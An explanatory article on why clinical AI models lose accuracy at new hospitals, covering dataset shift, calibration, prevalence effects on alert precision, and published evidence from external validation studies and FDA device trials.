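# How hospital settings expose weaknesses in clinical AI and make errors more likely

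## What does it mean for a hospital to expose a weakness in clinical AI?

Clinical AI systems are computer programs that use a learned model to inform the diagnosis, triage or treatment of patients. Hospitals use three main kinds. A risk score takes entries from the electronic health record, such as age, diagnoses and blood tests, and returns the probability of some event. QRISK, for instance, estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease. An image reader takes a scan or a photograph and returns a finding. ARDA, for instance, screens for diabetic eye disease. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) lists both QRISK and ARDA among models already in use. A language-model system takes text, such as a doctor's notes or a patient's account of symptoms, and writes a summary, an answer or a suggested diagnosis.

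Any of these can pass its tests and then make many more errors at a deployment site, meaning the hospital or clinic where staff use it, with its own patients, equipment, records and routines. Often the model already had a weakness that the tests were unlikely to reveal, and conditions at the new site expose it.

Developers train a risk score or an image reader on past cases with known answers, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. They keep some cases back for testing because a flexible model can overfit. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) explain in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that an overfit model relies partly on patterns that appear in its training set only by chance, so it does badly even on new cases from the same source. Developers train language models first on a vast body of general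 text, then test them on questions or patient cases that they have tried to keep out of that text.

A good score on held-out cases is evidence only that the model does well on more patients of the same kind. The held-out patients went to the same hospital and used the same scanners as the training patients, and the same staff wrote their records.

### What the tests measure

The usual performance measures are easiest to learn from a single example. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through a test of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Doctors would use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The test covered 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

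| Measure | Meaning | ADNEX in this test |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | The predicted risk at or above which the system flags a patient | 10%, which flagged 578 women |
| Sensitivity | Of the patients who have the condition, the share that the system flags | 414 of 434, or 95% |
| Specificity | Of the patients who do not have it, the share that the system leaves unflagged | 296 of 460, or 64% |
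| AUROC | The chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.91 |
| Calibration intercept | Whether predicted risks are on average too low (above 0) or too high (below 0) | 0.81, too low |
| Calibration slope | Whether predicted risks are too extreme (below 1) or too timid (above 1) | 0.93, about right |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The AUROC would stay at 0.91, but no woman's predicted risk could exceed 1%, so a 10% threshold would flag nobody and miss every cancer.

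Calibration is the match between predicted and observed risk. Its intercept and slope come from an equation that statisticians fit to the test patients:

ln(actual odds) = a + b × ln(predicted odds)

The slope is b, and the intercept is the value of a estimated with b held at 1. An intercept of 0.81 means the real odds were about 2.2 times the predicted odds, so when ADNEX predicted a 10% risk for these women, the real risk was about 20%. To illustrate the slope, suppose a model has b at 0.5 and a at 0. Patients it gives a 90% risk really have a 75% risk, and patients it gives a 10% risk really have a 25% risk.

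Doctors, or whoever sets the alert threshold, have to weigh the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX's users accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer patient who gets the right operation, and clinicians from different countries consider thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. Poor calibration also causes errors by shifting the effective threshold. If patients at one site have twice the risk the model predicts, a 10% threshold works like a 20% one, and the system fails to flag some patients the doctors meant to treat.

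A model can lose calibration at a new site even when its discrimination holds up. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* reports results for two English regions, each from a version of the model fitted without that region's data. The AUROC was nearly the same in both, at 0.79 in the North East and 0.80 in London, so it would not have revealed on its own that calibration differed. The calibration intercept was almost exactly 0 in the North East (with a wide margin of error) but 0.46 in London, which means that Londoners' odds of the outcome were about 1.6 times what the model predicted.

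Systems that answer in free text often return no score to rank or calibrate. Testers then count right and wrong answers instead, which makes it harder to predict errors.

### Where the test patients come from

The same performance measures mean different things depending on whose data produced them. In internal validation, developers test the model on the patient population that supplied the training data, by splitting or resampling the data. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of tools for gallbladder surgery, found studies that had pooled patients from several centres and then divided them at random. It rightly counts this as internal validation, because every hospital in the test set was also in the training set.

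Temporal validation tests a model on later patients from the same hospital, and researchers disagree about how to classify it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, treat it as external validation, while *Study protocol for the development and validation of a clinical prediction tool*, on deaths among patients with dementia, classifies it as internal. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* calls it a weak form of validation. It seems cleanest to treat it as a separate category and reserve "external validation" for testing the finished model on data from a place that supplied none of its training data.

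One external validation is weak evidence of how a model will perform at the next hospital, though. Researchers in Oslo built a model that predicts whether prostate cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, and *Development and evaluation of a lymph node invasion risk prediction model* reports its performance on three sets of patients. Its AUROC was 0.80 on later patients in Oslo and 0.83 at the San Raffaele hospital in Italy. At St. Olav's, another Norwegian hospital, it was 0.54, and the margin of error (0.43 to 0.64) includes 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. Pooling the three sets gave a respectable 0.75, which doesn't match the result at any of the three hospitals.

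This is the reason for local validation, which means testing a model on data from the site that plans to use it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues recommend it before any hospital starts using a model. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, suggest running the model silently at first, so that it makes predictions on real patients but clinicians don't see them.

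Many models are never tested externally. *Before Sepsis Strikes* reviewed 45 studies of AI that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and its complications after abdominal surgery. Fifteen of the studies had tested their main model on later patients, at an outside centre or through independent investigators. Nine reported an explicit analysis of calibration.

### The weakness and the trigger

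A hypothetical AI model might misread chest X-rays for 2% of ordinary patients but 30% of patients X-rayed in bed with a portable machine. The high error rate on bedside X-rays is the weakness, and a hospital exposes it by taking many of them, perhaps because it has a large intensive care unit. A weakness can go years without doing much harm if the model's users rarely encounter the cases that trigger it.

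The overall error rate at a site is a weighted average:

overall error = sum over groups of (the group's share of patients at the site × the model's error rate in that group)

The model misreads 2% of films from ordinary patients and 30% of films taken at the bedside. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 5% of films are taken at the bedside, so the overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. At the new hospital, 40% are taken at the bedside, and the unchanged model's error rate is 0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 30% = 13.2%. It misreads films from 132 of every 1,000 patients there, compared with 34 at the first hospital.

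The developers may not have noticed the weakness partly because the numbers were small. A test set of 200 films from the first hospital would contain about ten bedside films, with about three errors among them, which is few enough to mistake for chance.

A different mix of patients can also make a model look better. At a clinic where only 1% of films come from the bedside, the error rate drops to 2.3%, lower than in the model's own tests. Lasko and colleagues describe how this can happen with real conditions, many of which include subtypes that are easier to predict than others. They add that someone could rig a test by filling it with patients who have an easy subtype. A good external result could therefore mean that the model works well at the new site or that the patients there were easier to predict, and telling which requires knowing who the patients were.

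Something like this may have happened to one of the oldest clinical AI systems. AAPHelp, developed at the University of Leeds by a team under Tim de Dombal, estimated the probable causes of a patient's abdominal pain. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that its accuracy at a Scottish centre fell from 78% to 55% over 15 years, while that of the resident doctors held steady. One author, who worked on the original project, recalls that clinicians gradually stopped consulting the program about obvious cases. If so, hard cases became a larger share of those entered into it, and its overall accuracy would have dropped even if its error rates on obvious and hard cases had stayed the same. This explanation rests on an unpublished recollection, and much else could have changed over 15 years.

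Some groups of patients are missing from the training data entirely. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition among programs that diagnose skin lesions from images. The best program's balanced accuracy, which is its average hit rate across diagnoses, was 82.0% on familiar data and 58.8% on a set designed to look more like clinical practice. Diagnoses absent from the training data were particularly difficult. If a test also leaves out the groups missing from the training data, it gives no estimate of how the model will perform on them.

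The formula applies to error rates, and to sensitivity if one counts only patients who have the condition, but not to the AUROC, which also compares patients across groups. It also assumes that the error rate within each group is fixed, but a new scanner or a new disease can change that rate. Patients on the new scanner could be treated as a separate group whose share used to be zero, but if groups can be drawn that freely, any failure can be called a hidden weakness after the fact, and the term explains nothing. The distinction is useful when someone can name the group and measure the model's error rate in it, preferably before the hospital encounters those errors in practice.

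### Four kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is the general name for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Doctors encountered the problem long before they had the term. Lasko and colleagues write that Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and that it failed on outside data. In *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’, Machine Learning*, Lilford reports that the diagnostic system AAPHelp was right 92% of the time in Leeds but 65% in Copenhagen, and attributes the gap to differences in age, sex and referral patterns. Wong and colleagues report that later versions, trained on larger and more varied data from several countries, showed much smaller differences between sites.

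The current medical use of the term "dataset shift" owes much to Adarsh Subbaswamy and Suchi Saria's 2020 article *From development to deployment* and to a 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues, which cites the article and turns the idea into a checklist for clinicians. In the letter, the term refers to a mismatch that makes a system underperform. It seems better to use it for any difference, because some differences do no harm and testing is needed to identify them.

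Hospital staff would naturally sort shifts by cause, as the letter does under technology, population and behaviour. Statisticians sort them by what changes in the relation between the inputs X (everything the model receives) and the outcome Y (what it tries to predict). *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software that detects such changes, describes three kinds this way. Changes in measurement are a fourth kind.

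In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while the risk for any given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. The standard example is a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. Halamka and Cerrato's *Shift Happens* describes what appears to be a real case, in which a palliative-care model trained on people from the community around Rochester, Minnesota, did not work well at the Mayo Clinic, a referral centre whose patients' illnesses differ greatly in severity. The paper gives no figures, so we can't check whether P(Y|X) stayed the same. When it does, a model that had learned the relation correctly for every kind of patient would stay calibrated. Problems arise with the kinds of patients the model saw too rarely in training to learn from.

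Prevalence shift, which some papers call label shift or prior shift, means that how common the disease is, P(Y), changes while its signs, P(X|Y), stay the same. In a study of ovarian tumours across 17 centres, which Van Calster and colleagues cite in the 2023 paper, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Predicted risks that are right on average for the oncology centres will be too high elsewhere, even if malignant tumours look the same everywhere.

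Concept shift changes P(Y|X), so the same inputs indicate a different risk. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert from the software company Epic Systems because it was raising false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, explain that the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They do not say how many alarms were false. Language models face a similar problem with differences in wording. Butler and colleagues mention models trained on Western medical data that fail to adapt to local dialects and to how people in poorer countries describe their symptoms.

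Acquisition shift occurs when differences in the device, software or measuring procedure produce different data for the same patient. A vendor ran its CT stroke detector on ten Mayo Clinic patients known to have had strokes, and it detected only one. Halamka and Cerrato, who work for Mayo, attribute the failure to radiation dose. They say the clinic had cut its dose to 25% of the industry standard, which changed the images' signal-to-noise ratio, and that the vendor had not trained its system on such images. Ten patients are too few to estimate the detector's sensitivity, but nine misses are hard to attribute to chance in a product that works elsewhere.

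Real shifts in healthcare usually combine these types, according to Butler and colleagues, and *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures much the same. The cases above support this. The Michigan letter blames both changes in patients' demographic characteristics and the changed meaning of a fever. Troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, is another example. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* notes that older troponin tests came back positive almost only during a heart attack, whereas newer, more sensitive ones can be positive in a variety of conditions. When a hospital changes its test, the same patient may go from negative to positive, which is acquisition shift. A positive result also becomes weaker evidence of a heart attack, which is concept shift. The statistics alone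 may not reveal what caused a change, and a model trained on the old test keeps producing risks with no warning that anything is wrong.

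## How much accuracy is lost at a new site?

In published tests, a model's AUROC typically falls by about 0.03 to 0.05 when it is used outside the site that supplied its training data. Individual results range from a gain of at least 0.10 to a drop of 0.20 or more, and the models studied don't evenly represent those that hospitals use.

### Systems already in use

In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) pooled 171 studies covering 209,772 patients. They included only models that a regulator had approved or that hospitals and clinics were already using, and compared them with clinicians who judged the same cases. They measured accuracy, the share of all cases that the model or the clinician got right.

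In the review, the AI was right in 82.9% of cases and clinicians in 77.3% when the model was used in the country or city where it was built. In a different country or city (out-of-distribution use), the AI was right in 74.1% of cases and clinicians in 76.3%. The AI's errors rose from 171 to 259 per 1,000 cases, an increase of about half.

The clinicians serve as a rough control. If the cases elsewhere had been harder, clinicians would presumably have made many more mistakes too, but their accuracy was only one point lower. This isn't conclusive, since a case can be hard for a program and easy for a doctor.

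Chen and colleagues compare the AI with the clinicians within each group of studies, but they report no test of the AI's 8.8-point gap between its home site and other sites. They also don't state in the text how many studies are in the second group. The clinicians' accuracy across all the studies was 77.8%, which is higher than in either group. An average can't be higher than both of its parts, so either the two groups leave out some of the studies or one of the figures is wrong.

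The definition of home ground is also loose. A hospital across town counts as home even if its scanners and records are quite different. The definition mentions both country and city, so it is unclear whether a move from Boston to Chicago counts as home. Some of the home results may therefore already include a change of hospital.

Chen and colleagues seem too generous in concluding that AI loses its lead in underrepresented groups but still performs about as well as clinicians. At new sites, the difference between AI and clinicians had a P value of .45, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear 45% of the time if the two were equally accurate. Such a result can't establish that they are equal. In lower-middle-income countries, AI was right in 76.7% of cases and clinicians in 82.2%. This difference was also not statistically significant, probably because it rests on about eight groups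 of patients. The review found no studies from low-income countries.

### The same model in two places

It is more informative to compare each model's performance on its developers' data with its performance on outside data. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) did this in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* for 86 deep learning programs that diagnose from medical images, drawn from studies published between 2015 and early 2021. Deep learning is a method that trains many-layered neural networks. Seventy of the programs did worse on outside data. On performance measures that run from 0 to 1, such as the AUROC, 42 programs lost at least 0.05, and 21 of those lost at least 0.10.

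If moving to a new site made no difference, scores would fall for about half the programs and rise for the other half, so 70 falls out of 86 is far too many to be chance. The size of each change is less certain. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a trade report on the review, notes that the outside datasets were significantly smaller than the ones used in development, and smaller tests give less precise results. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.85 measured on 50 patients with a disease and 50 without it has a margin of error of nearly 0.08. Some of the apparent losses of 0.05 could therefore be chance.

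Part of the drop may also occur because the model's score at the original site was too high. Developers who try many versions of a model and report the one with the best internal result will tend to pick one that scored well partly by chance, and its score would fall on any new set of patients.

According to AuntMinnie, 40 of the 86 programs changed by less than 0.05 in either direction, and four improved by at least that much. In Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, the reviewers attribute the largest improvement to the outside data, which came from a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples.

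Yu and colleagues found no feature of a study that predicted how much accuracy its program lost at a new site. Neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions that contributed to it had a statistically significant effect. This is surprising, since more varied training data ought to help, but it's weak evidence that variety is useless. The studies differed too much in body part, disease and performance measure for Yu and colleagues to combine them into a single estimate, and such differences can easily hide a real effect.

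Later reviews have found similar losses. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* covers models that use routine data to predict which intensive-care patients will deteriorate. In the 84 of 572 studies that included an external validation, the AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 (uncertainty range 0.027 to 0.052). Given pairs of one patient who deteriorates and one who doesn't, a model whose AUROC drops by that much from 0.85 would rank the wrong patient higher in 187 of every 1,000 pairs, up from 150.

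*Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, another review of intensive-care models, found that the AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reports a median drop of about 0.03 for studies published since 2022. However, only six studies met its criteria, and only four of those gave an AUROC for both sites, so this review adds little to the earlier one.

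Much less evidence of this kind exists for language-model systems. The reviews above cover image readers and risk scores, and Chen and colleagues warn that their sample probably underrepresents language-model systems.

### A sepsis model that kept its accuracy

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has used a model called Sepsis Watch since November 2018 to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Its developers trained it on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four.

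Summa's overall AUROC of 0.92 is higher or lower than Duke's depending on which Duke figure is used. The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives 0.882 for Duke patients held back from training and 0.943 for later Duke patients, and elsewhere gives 0.83 for the original model. Summa's figure falls within that range, so there is no sign of a large loss.

The preprint's methods section describes no retraining on Summa's data. It also doesn't explain how the team matched Summa's records to the model's inputs, which include vital signs, laboratory results, medications and the previous year's diagnoses. Someone had to make sure that each entry fit the model's definition of that input, and another hospital might do that less carefully.

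The way the team defined sepsis may also have helped. They counted patients as septic if they had at least two signs of inflammation (such as a fever or a fast heart rate), an order for a blood culture and a sign of organ damage. Several of these come from measurements that the model also receives as inputs, and a heart rate of 110 means the same in Ohio as in North Carolina. A model that had to predict which patients local doctors would diagnose with sepsis could be harder to move to a new hospital.

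Sepsis Watch's alerts would not have worked equally well in all four departments, even though its AUROC was high in each. Valan and colleagues calculated how many sepsis cases the system would catch if each department set its alert threshold so that one alert in five was correct. It would catch 76% at Akron City Hospital but 27% at Green, a stand-alone emergency department, although Green had the highest AUROC of the four. The most likely reason is that sepsis is rarer at Green, which makes it harder to keep false alarms down to four in every five alerts. The 27% also depends heavily on that target. If Green accepted about one correct alert in six, the system would catch 60% of cases there.

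The researchers ran the model on old records, so the study can't show whether clinicians would have acted on the alerts. Most of the authors also work at Duke, which built the model. Still, it was a large test in a different kind of health system, and it shows that a risk score can move to a new site without losing much discrimination.

Such results seem to be unusual. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a paper on sepsis therapy, calls them uncommon. Valan and colleagues contrast their results with those of the Epic Sepsis Model, which performed much worse in another American health system. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* lists a 2021 emergency department model whose AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.75 at a second site.

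### What the averages hide

Some reviews compare the average result of models tested where they were developed with the average result of models tested elsewhere. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.839 from 25 studies with internal validation and 0.830 from eight with external validation. Most of the 25 studies contributed no external result, so the difference of 0.009 does not measure how much a model's AUROC falls when it moves to a new site.

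Comparing the average home AUROC of all models with the average external AUROC of only those tested elsewhere can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose five strong models have an AUROC of 0.90 at home and five weak ones have 0.80. Researchers test only the strong ones elsewhere, and each falls to 0.85. The home and external averages are then both 0.85, although every model tested elsewhere lost 0.05.

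*Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a review of programs that detect macular degeneration (a disease of the retina) in photographs, has the same problem. It found a sensitivity of 0.91 in studies with external validation and 0.90 in those without. The gap between home and other sites in Chen and colleagues' review also comes from comparing different studies. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model's performance at home with its own performance elsewhere, but this does not remove the effect of easier or harder patients at the new site.

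Selective publication also distorts the published losses, but it is hard to know in which direction. Developers may never publish the result when their model fails elsewhere, which would make the published losses too small, while independent researchers may be keener to report a well-known product's failure than its success, which would make them too large. Chen and colleagues suspect that studies from poorer countries report mainly successes. Much of the evidence about new hospitals also comes from two well-known American datasets, which account for 83% of the validated studies in the intensive-care review.

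Variation around the average is the biggest difficulty for a hospital deciding whether to use a model. In the intensive-care review, the mean loss was 0.037, but nearly half of the results showed a loss of more than 0.05. Taken at face value, those figures mean that the average loss in the rest was less than 0.025.

*Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports an even wider spread for models that diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease. Across nine studies with external validation, the pooled sensitivity was 0.90 (margin of error 0.77 to 0.96). The 95% prediction interval, the range where the result of another similar study would probably fall, ran from 0.32 to 0.99. On this evidence, such a model could catch anywhere from about a third of lupus cases to nearly all of them at a new hospital.

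Results for individual models vary in the same way. The examples in the table come from Suleman and colleagues and from *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a review that lists each study's home and external results.

| What the model detects | Measure | Original data | New data | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease, from brain MRI | Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% | *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* |
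| Covid-19 or influenza, from chest CT | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.90 | Suleman and colleagues |
| Neck fractures, from CT | Sensitivity | 85% | 86% | Suleman and colleagues |
| Neck fractures, from CT (same model) | Specificity | 94% | 70% | Suleman and colleagues |
| Parkinson's disease, from molecules in body fluids | AUROC | 0.83 | 0.72 | *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* |
| Parkinson's disease, from voice recordings | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.78 | *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* |

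The neck-fracture program's sensitivity stayed about the same at the new site, but false alarms rose from 6 to 30 in every 100 people without a fracture. The exact figure is uncertain because the new patients were older and the study compared only 50 people with fractures and 50 without. Still, a fivefold increase is large enough to matter to the radiologists who would have to check the flagged scans.

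### How few devices have evidence on patient outcomes

The harm caused by lost accuracy depends partly on clinicians, who may catch the program's mistakes or ignore its correct alerts. Researchers have to measure patient outcomes to find out how a system affects patients, and they have seldom done so.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials and publications on all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link 34 devices to a registered trial and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Three devices had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar substitute for such outcomes.

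American rules allow this. Most of the devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), which doesn't require a new clinical trial if the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already authorised.

The true number may be higher than three. The team found trial registrations through links in the FDA's device summaries, some of which weren't available in full, and didn't search systematically for unregistered validation studies. Manufacturers may also have unpublished results. The team didn't count trials of ordinary medical devices, so we can't conclude from its figures that manufacturers test AI less thoroughly than other equipment.

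The existing trials are of limited help to a hospital unlike the ones that took part. Twenty-three of the 34 ran only in the United States, and nine reported separate results for at least one subgroup of patients. The team found registered trials for three of the 1,059 radiology devices.

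## How do different patients and disease rates change the errors?

A clinical AI system with the same sensitivity and specificity at two hospitals can still raise mostly correct alerts at one and mostly false alarms at the other, because prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) differs. Low prevalence probably limited Sepsis Watch at Green, the emergency department where sepsis was rarer.

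Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Alerts that are correct | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or 15.5% |
| Errors | 20 missed cases, 80 false alarms | 2 missed cases, 98 false alarms |

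The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The system makes 100 errors at each hospital, so its accuracy is 90% at both. But about two in three alerts at the first hospital are for patients who are sick, compared with fewer than one in six at the second.

The totals match only because the sensitivity and specificity are equal here. When they differ, accuracy also changes with prevalence, and so do some other common measures. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) describes a program with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary score where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, is 0.70 when half the images show disease but 0.56 when one in ten does, even though the program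 is the same. A different disease rate could therefore explain some of the accuracy that models appear to lose at new sites, but it can't explain a drop in AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence.

### RARE25, a test at a realistic disease rate

Developers need enough sick patients to measure sensitivity, so they often test on data in which the disease is far more common than in practice. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes the RARE25 challenge, a 2025 competition that shows how much this can make a program look better than it is.

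The competition was about Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet caused by long-term acid reflux. People with the condition have regular endoscopies so that doctors can find neoplasia (early cancer or the abnormal tissue that precedes it) while it is still easy to treat, although well under 1% of them develop cancer each year.

The organisers gave the teams 3,095 images from two Dutch centres, of which 158 showed neoplasia. They kept back a test set from 12 centres, with 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it. About one in eight images in that set shows neoplasia, far more than in routine practice, so they also drew 1,000 random samples from it, each with all the normal images and one neoplasia image for every 100 normal ones. They then calculated each program's PPV at the threshold where it detected 90% of the neoplasia images.

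Eleven teams from seven countries submitted a final program. The winner, from the German Cancer Research Center, had an AUROC of 0.920 on the full test set, where 32% of its alerts were correct (its positive predictive value, or PPV). At the realistic ratio, its PPV was 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each correct alert, and no team's PPV reached 4%.

Lower prevalence accounts for almost all of the drop in the winning program's PPV. Its PPV of 32% on the full set implies that it flagged about 27% of the normal images. At the same false-alarm rate, with 100 normal images for every abnormal one, the PPV would be 3.3%.

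A program that flagged images at random would be right about 1% of the time, so 3.5% is better than chance. Whether it is good enough depends on what each alert leads to. Endoscopists might accept 28 false alarms for each correct one if an alert means a second look at a patch of tissue, but probably not if it means a biopsy. Jaspers and colleagues expect the false alarms to lengthen procedures and reduce trust, effects that a competition on stored images couldn't measure.

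The programs' performance also varied for reasons other than prevalence. The University of Tokyo team's program had an average AUROC of 0.946 on held-out parts of the training data but 0.771 on a separate set of images. The team attributes the drop to differences between centres and imaging conditions, although every image in the competition came from the same endoscopy system.

### Correcting the predicted risk

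Many systems show doctors a predicted risk, and a change in prevalence makes that number wrong too. Simple arithmetic can fix it if the prevalence is the only thing that has changed. By Bayes' rule, for any patient:

odds of disease = prevalence odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common the patient's signs and test results are among people with the disease than among people without it. If the disease has the same signs at both hospitals, this ratio stays the same and only the prevalence odds differ. So:

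corrected odds = predicted odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

In the example above, the prevalence odds are 0.25 at the first hospital (20 to 80) and 0.0204 at the second (2 to 98), so the correction factor is 0.082. A predicted risk of 50% means odds of 1, which the correction reduces to 0.082, or a risk of about 7.5%. If the second hospital wants to flag patients whose real risk is at least 10%, it has to either correct the predictions or raise the threshold on the uncorrected ones to about 58%.

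The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it leaves their ranking and the AUROC unchanged.

The old prevalence has to be the one built into the model, which may not match the prevalence at any hospital. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* notes that developers often over-represent a rare disease in the training data, and that this causes prevalence shift more often than real differences between populations do.

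In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested EchoNext-Mini, a model that looks for heart disease in electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), on 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital. It predicted an average risk of 40% for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, but only 5.1% of the patients had it. The move to Boston was probably not the main cause, because the model did much the same on its developers' own test data from New York, where it predicted an average risk of 34% and 5.3% of patients had the condition. Its internal settings were close to what one would expect if every condition affected half of all patients.

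Otabor and colleagues corrected the odds with the disease rates in the New York training data, so they needed no information about who was ill in Boston. The average predicted risk of aortic stenosis then came within about half a percentage point of the real rate. The correction worked less well for pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart). The corrected risk averaged about 2.2%, while the recorded rate in Boston was 0.6%. That rate may be too low because the relevant field was blank for most patients, and the researchers counted those patients as free of the condition.

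Other tests of the correction have also had mixed results. Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, used data from five countries in South-East Asia, where between 16% and 61% of the patients studied had dengue. They trained a simple model on each dataset and tested it on the others. Correcting for the known prevalence improved the fit in 20 of 28 pairings. They also tried three ways to estimate the new prevalence from the model's predictions, but none was reliable. A hospital using the correction should therefore find its disease rate some other way.

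In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, 26.1% of the development cases and 47.8% of the test cases were malignant. A correction reduced the calibration error by 39%, so most of it remained.

### When the disease also looks different

The correction fails if the signs of disease change along with its prevalence, as they often do when a model built on hospital patients is used in primary care. Butler and colleagues explain that hospital patients are typically sicker, or a general practitioner has already selected them for referral. Patients in primary care tend to be at an earlier stage of the disease, so a model trained on advanced cases may not recognise their disease.

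Suppose the second hospital in the example is instead a general practice, where the 20 sick patients have early disease and the system's sensitivity is only 60%. It now misses eight of them rather than two. Among the 890 patients it doesn't flag, the real risk of disease is 0.9%. The correction still uses a sensitivity of 90%, so it would put that risk at 0.2% and falsely reassure doctors about the patients the system missed.

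*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* mentions a model for detecting deep vein clots that was less sensitive and less specific in primary care than in the hospital where researchers developed it. The paper gives this as an example of prevalence shift, which it defines broadly. A change in prevalence alone would have left both measures unchanged, so something else must have differed. Smaller or earlier clots could explain the lower sensitivity. They are less likely to explain the lower specificity, which is measured only in patients without a clot.

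Prevalence alone doesn't show whether the correction's assumption holds. *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* uses the correction to adjust a risk model from a prevalence of 45.6% to one of 24.5%, and cautions that the assumptions about the patients may be critical.

### Why the AUROC can fall when every risk is right

Case mix, the make-up of a site's patients by age, severity and other illnesses, can lower the AUROC even if the model gives every patient the correct risk. At a clinic where half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk, such a model would have an AUROC of 0.90. At a clinic where half have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk, it would have an AUROC of 0.60. Prevalence is 50% at both clinics, but patients at the second have more similar risks, so even correct risk estimates can't separate the sick from the healthy very well.

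EchoNext-Mini's AUROC for any structural heart disease was 0.773 in patients under 65, 0.751 in those aged 65 to 79, and 0.732 in those aged 80 and over. For all ages together it was 0.790, higher than in any single age group. This is probably because heart disease becomes more common with age, so it is easier to rank an 85-year-old against a 40-year-old than against another 85-year-old. A hospital that treats mainly the very old would get a lower AUROC from the same model.

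Otabor and colleagues think case mix probably explains the decline with age and the lower AUROC in inpatients (0.773, compared with 0.796 in outpatients). It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the calibration slope also fell from 0.91 in the youngest group to 0.79 in the oldest, which means the predicted risks were more exaggerated for older patients.

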